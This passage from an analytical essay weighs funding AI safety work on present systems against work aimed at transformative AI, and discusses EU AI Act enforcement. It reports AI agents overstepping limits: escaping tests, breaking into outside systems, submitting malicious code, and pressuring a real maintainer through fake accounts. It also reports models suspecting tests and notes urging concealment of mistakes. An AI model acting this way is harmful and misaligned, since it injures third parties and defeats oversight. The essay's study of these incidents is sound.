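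One critic replied that the method was the main difference between ChatGPT and earlier models, and that ChatGPT had brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI. The critic also cited Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which had apparently been through only the next best kind of training and behaved so badly that it seemed commercially unworkable. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good the models had become.

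Christiano and the critic disagreed less once they made numerical estimates. The critic estimated total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, and that the whole ChatGPT release had probably brought it forward by one to four weeks. The critic still thought each of these extra dollars would speed up AI three to five times as much as the average dollar in the field.

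Another commenter argued that Christiano's safety work had achieved nothing if other people would have developed the method anyway, and had done harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner can matter a great deal, and that a harmful side effect must be weighed against the benefits. Weighing the two is the right way to settle the question, and the earlier example gives a rough idea of their sizes.

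In that example, a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives within ten years means an expected loss of 25 million lives. If the chance of arrival is spread evenly over the decade, bringing transformative AI forward by one week adds about 0.019 percentage points to that chance, or about 48,000 expected deaths. Four weeks adds about 190,000. Safety work that speeds up arrival by one to four weeks would therefore have to remove between 0.2% and 0.8% of the risk to break even.

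These figures probably overstate the harm, because they include catastrophes that would have happened anyway, just after the ten years. Over a longer period, the main harm is the lost weeks of preparation. But in the example, $1 billion of safety work removes only 1% of the risk, so even a delay or speed-up of a few weeks matters.

### Newer models that attack less

The most direct way to test whether technical work carries over is to follow one kind of failure through several generations of models. An incident in July 2026 shows how difficult that is. UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The test ran with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real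 people and organisations.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The attack caused no real harm.

An early warning of a failure reduces the later risk only if somebody finds a fix in time. Anthropic called the earlier Mythos Preview its best-aligned model at that point, but reported that it could take concerning actions to get around obstacles, as Claude Opus 4.6 also could. Mythos 5 still had this failure, which had appeared earlier in a milder form.

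Järviniemi and colleagues then replayed the incident in a simulation and edited the model's notes to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run, even though, when asked separately, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Teaching a model to give the right answer about harm doesn't guarantee that it will act on that answer during a long task.

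The researchers also built 100 new simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
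| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 came from better alignment and how much from the model suspecting that it was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be taking a test of its alignment, and Anthropic's newer models suspected this far more often. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may not behave well otherwise, so the drop may overstate how well safety training worked.

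If Mythos 5.1 would otherwise have attacked as often as Mythos 5, suspicion of a test would have to have prevented about 99.5% of its attacks to explain the whole drop. That seems high, so some of the improvement is probably real. But models can suspect a test without writing it down, and a donor still can't tell whether safety training prevented nearly all of the attacks or only half.

Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might behave better when it believes real people could get hurt, so its 32% may be too high.

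Progress on one failure doesn't guarantee progress on another either. OpenAI monitors the summaries that its models write for themselves during training, and looks for instructions to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that OpenAI found such instructions in 2.15% of the summaries from GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% of those from the newer GPT-6 Astra, about an eighth of the rate. But Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol in UK AISI's scenarios.

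### Adding a carry-over share

Work that reduces both catastrophe risk and present-day harm belongs in both lines of the basic calculation:

> Benefit per dollar of work on present systems = current harm × share removed per dollar + c × benefit per dollar of work aimed at transformative AI

The carry-over share, c, is the catastrophe risk removed by a dollar spent on present systems, divided by the risk removed by a dollar spent on research aimed directly at transformative AI. Research aimed at transformative AI also has to run its experiments on present systems, so the estimate of how much risk it removes should already account for any doubt about whether its results will carry over.

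One way to estimate c is to break it into parts:

> c = chance the method still works × its effect compared with direct research × part that nobody else would have done − harm from speeding up AI

Suppose a method has a 50% chance of still working and, if it does, would remove half as much risk as direct research. Suppose also that 40% of this benefit would have come from ordinary AI development anyway, and that speeding up AI cancels another 5 percentage points. Then c is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.05, or 10%. If the last term were larger than the product before it, c would be negative. A donor who has already discounted today's work because it may become outdated would count that doubt twice by including it in c.

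In the earlier examples, a $10 million improvement to a chatbot prevents 700 suicides, while the same money spent on direct research saves 2,500 lives in expectation if transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving. The number of lives saved by research rises or falls in proportion to that probability.

| Chance of transformative AI | Lives saved by direct research | By the chatbot improvement, if c is 10% | Carry-over share at which they tie |
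|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 250 | 725 | The chatbot improvement wins even at zero |
| 3% | 750 | 775 | 7% |
| 5% | 1,250 | 825 | 44% |
| 10% | 2,500 | 950 | 72% |
| 20% | 5,000 | 1,200 | 86% |

If the probability is 3%, the chatbot improvement saves more lives than direct research with a carry-over share of only 10%, but if the probability is 10%, the share would have to be 72%. None of the experiments above supports a figure that high for a change to one chatbot. If direct research is ten times less effective than the example assumes, it saves only 250 lives at a probability of 10%, and the chatbot improvement saves more even with no carry-over.

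The carry-over share also affects the choice between two projects on present systems. Suppose a $10 million interpretability project prevents only 50 deaths now but has a carry-over share of 50%. If transformative AI has a 3% chance of arriving, the interpretability project saves an expected 425 lives and the chatbot improvement saves 775. At 10%, the interpretability project saves 1,300 and the chatbot improvement saves 950. The two save the same expected number of lives at 6.5%.

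## Whether rules and institutions for present AI carry over

Laws and regulators might carry over even where technical methods don't, because a government can use the same legal power on a chatbot and on a far more dangerous system. Creating that power takes time, though. The EU's AI Act began to take effect in August 2024, but the European Commission couldn't enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, a delay longer than the 18-month run-up to superhuman AI in Gan's model. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments can't wait for transformative AI before building institutions to deal with it, because building them takes years.

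Before August 2026, the Commission relied on companies' voluntary cooperation to examine new models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic declined to discuss the cyber risks of its Mythos model with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson said that once its new powers began, the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos if needed.

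Incident reporting can carry over too, because companies can learn from each other's accidents. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test on 9 July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, this apparently prompted Anthropic to review more than 140,000 of its own test runs, and it found three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the Commission before they told the public. Regulators and competitors therefore learned that models were getting out of test environments while the damage was still small.

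Independent evaluators and trained staff also take years to develop, and a regulator can have them work on ordinary products in the meantime. The European Commission now has a panel of 60 outside experts, a complaints tool and a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Even with full access, evaluators will have to allow for models that pick up signs of being tested.

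Liability probably carries over least. A company that has to pay for its agents' break-ins has a reason to build better containment, which might also hold a more dangerous system. But no company could pay for the deaths of billions of people, so the threat of a lawsuit can't reflect a loss of that size. Plaintiffs can also struggle to prove what caused a harm, as the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide show.

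### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust forecasts of AI catastrophe, looked for policies that don't depend on them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat AI as a powerful but ordinary technology that will spread slowly through the economy. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Better measurements could show whether it would hit or miss, but until they came in, 2% was the right figure for anyone deciding whether to prepare.

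Narayanan and Kapoor's main recommendation is resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Governments act in advance, but the aim is to limit the damage whatever its source. They sort the policies into four groups:

- Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- Building the capacity to respond, for example through research on risks, transparency rules and technical expertise in government.
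- Preparing specific defences, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.
- Spreading control of AI more widely, through competition, openly released models and several regulators instead of one.

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies because these should help whichever forecast is right. They admit that the fourth might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and recommend pursuing it cautiously while being ready to change course. The case for the fourth group therefore depends on how likely each outcome is, because a government deciding whether to encourage open models has to weigh a benefit if AI stays ordinary against a danger if it doesn't.

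Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence for resilience comes from computer security. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they point out that governments didn't restrict access to the internet in response to computer worms. Companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at repairing it. Free tools that could find flaws on a scale no person could match came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders had deeper access to their own systems than attackers did. The transition was rough, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

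The main objection is that resilience to accidents and misuse does little against AI that escapes human control. After a computer worm spreads, people can study it and repair the damage. A capable AI might copy itself elsewhere, find new security flaws and interfere with the repairs, so people might not get a chance to recover. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the assumption that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs, but accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct.

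The July incidents give each side some support. The Claude models got in through weak passwords and unprotected access points, so ordinary security would probably have stopped them. OpenAI's agents got out of their test through a previously unknown flaw, which is much harder to prepare for. Resilience therefore seems useful against escaped agents of roughly present ability, but less useful as they improve.

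A donor can allow for this by dividing up the risk. Suppose half the risk of catastrophe comes from misuse and half from AI that escapes control. If $1 billion of resilience work removes 2% of the misuse risk and none of the risk from escape, it removes 1% of the total, the same share as the safety work in the earlier example. If only a tenth of the risk comes from misuse, the same work removes 0.2% of the total, and the break-even probability against the $5,000 remedy rises from 8% to 40%. In either case, the benefits for present AI are additional.

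### Funding useful work whatever its motive

Open Philanthropy expected transformative AI to matter a great deal, yet it supported much of the same work. According to its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, it looks for work likely to improve the outcome of transformative AI, whether or not the people doing that work are interested in the subject. Much of what it planned to fund concerned more immediate problems.

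Open Philanthropy asked only whether a policy would help if transformative AI came. A policy passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test if it helps, or at least does no harm, under either forecast. Training government staff passes both tests. Encouraging open models might fail Open Philanthropy's test even if it did a lot of good before transformative AI came.

Open Philanthropy found the test hard to apply because it often couldn't tell whether a policy would help or harm. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. In its example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing, so it costs $25,000 per expected unit. A second $1 million grant has the same 40% chance of success, but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected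 benefit is 20 units, so each costs $50,000. If the risk of harm also halved the value of the safety work in the earlier example, the break-even probability for that work would rise from 8% to 16%.

Open Philanthropy's historical model was the Nunn-Lugar Act, a US law passed as the Soviet Union was breaking up. Many people feared that some of the more than 27,000 Soviet nuclear weapons would reach terrorists or hostile states. Two foundations funded a task force on the problem, and its report persuaded Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar to act. Nunn recalled that they built a consensus among senators within three to four weeks. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles. It had also expanded to other kinds of weapons and to countries besides Russia, so an institution built for one danger carried over to others.

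The analogy between the Nunn-Lugar programme and AI governance is weak in several places. Inspectors could count the existing warheads, though that didn't measure how many thefts the programme prevented, and AI governance has no comparable count. Nuclear weapons also depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor argue that rivals can match the most advanced AI within months. Most importantly, Nunn and Lugar were responding to a danger they could already describe, but a rule for present AI has to work on systems that nobody has built yet.

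### The AI Act and the escaped agents

Legislators wrote the EU's AI Act partly with transformative AI in mind. Its rules for the most advanced general-purpose models cover loss of control as well as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Act also bans apps that make fake nude images of real people, and the European Commission's AI Office has shared responsibility for enforcing that ban since 2 December 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

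Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers over the companies that provide general-purpose models:

- The AI Office can demand documents and other information.
- If these aren't enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code.
- It can require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw the model from the market.

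The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. The limit for withholding information or refusing access is 1% or €7.5 million.

The AI Office used the first power within a month. In late August it sent information requests to more than 30 companies, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). In October the EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *KI-Angriffe* (dpa, 2026).

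On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month, or possibly in January. Officially, the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies. It had not announced a breach or a fine.

The companies may have a defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that the July incidents fall outside the law. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's reply that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

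That reading would let the Commission act after an escape but would do less to prevent one, because the company would have no duty under the rules to contain an agent until it got out. The Commission has a better argument in the duty to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, finds this duty in both the Act and its Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Bloomberg's sources suggest a similar approach, which would treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

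However, that duty applies only to models the Act already covers, and one of the models involved may not be covered. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's finding that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. Pistillo thinks a company's own use of an AI system can count as putting it into service, unless the system exists solely for scientific research and development. But the Act's definition refers to own use "in the Union", which might not include an American company's use of a model in the United States. An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, helps the Commission by suggesting that the obligations should always apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most advanced and potentially harmful ones.

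The uncertainty matters even more for transformative AI, because a company may use its most capable model, before releasing it, to develop the next one. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and the next such period could be more dangerous. California's SB 53 requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of advanced models. The European case suggests that powers to demand information carry over easily to a new kind of failure, but that a law written for products on the market may not cover a system its developer never sells.

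### What the rules cost

A rule can also use the wrong measure of danger. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed to reach a given level of ability each year (an invented rate). After three years, a developer could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the computing, and the presumption would not apply to the new model. The Commission can amend the criteria, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains, but people first have to notice the problem and agree on a new threshold.

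Categories can go out of date in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that labelling a whole field such as insurance or hiring "high-risk" treats software that reads scanned forms like software that makes decisions about people. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that policymakers spent a decade designing their tools around predictive AI, the kind that scores borrowers or job applicants, and will need new ones to enforce rules on generative AI.

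Enforcement also uses up political support. Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July 2026, according to The Next Web, and proceedings against two more American companies could worsen the dispute. In California, an earlier AI safety bill united its opponents into a lasting camp. A government that uses its influence on a minor rule may have less left for one that could prevent a catastrophe.

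The AI Office also has limited staff time. Christoph considers it badly understaffed for its task and cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that many of the office's first requests concerned copyright and training data. This work may help authors and artists, and it gives officials practice in using their powers, but it doesn't directly make an AI catastrophe less likely.

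He also warns that the system could produce paperwork that satisfies the law without giving anyone useful information about safety. Anthropic's three incidents show how that could happen. The Claude models were running in supposedly secure test environments that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. A document describing the intended precautions could have looked complete without revealing the error. An outside evaluator who tried to reach the internet from inside the test would have had a good chance of finding it.
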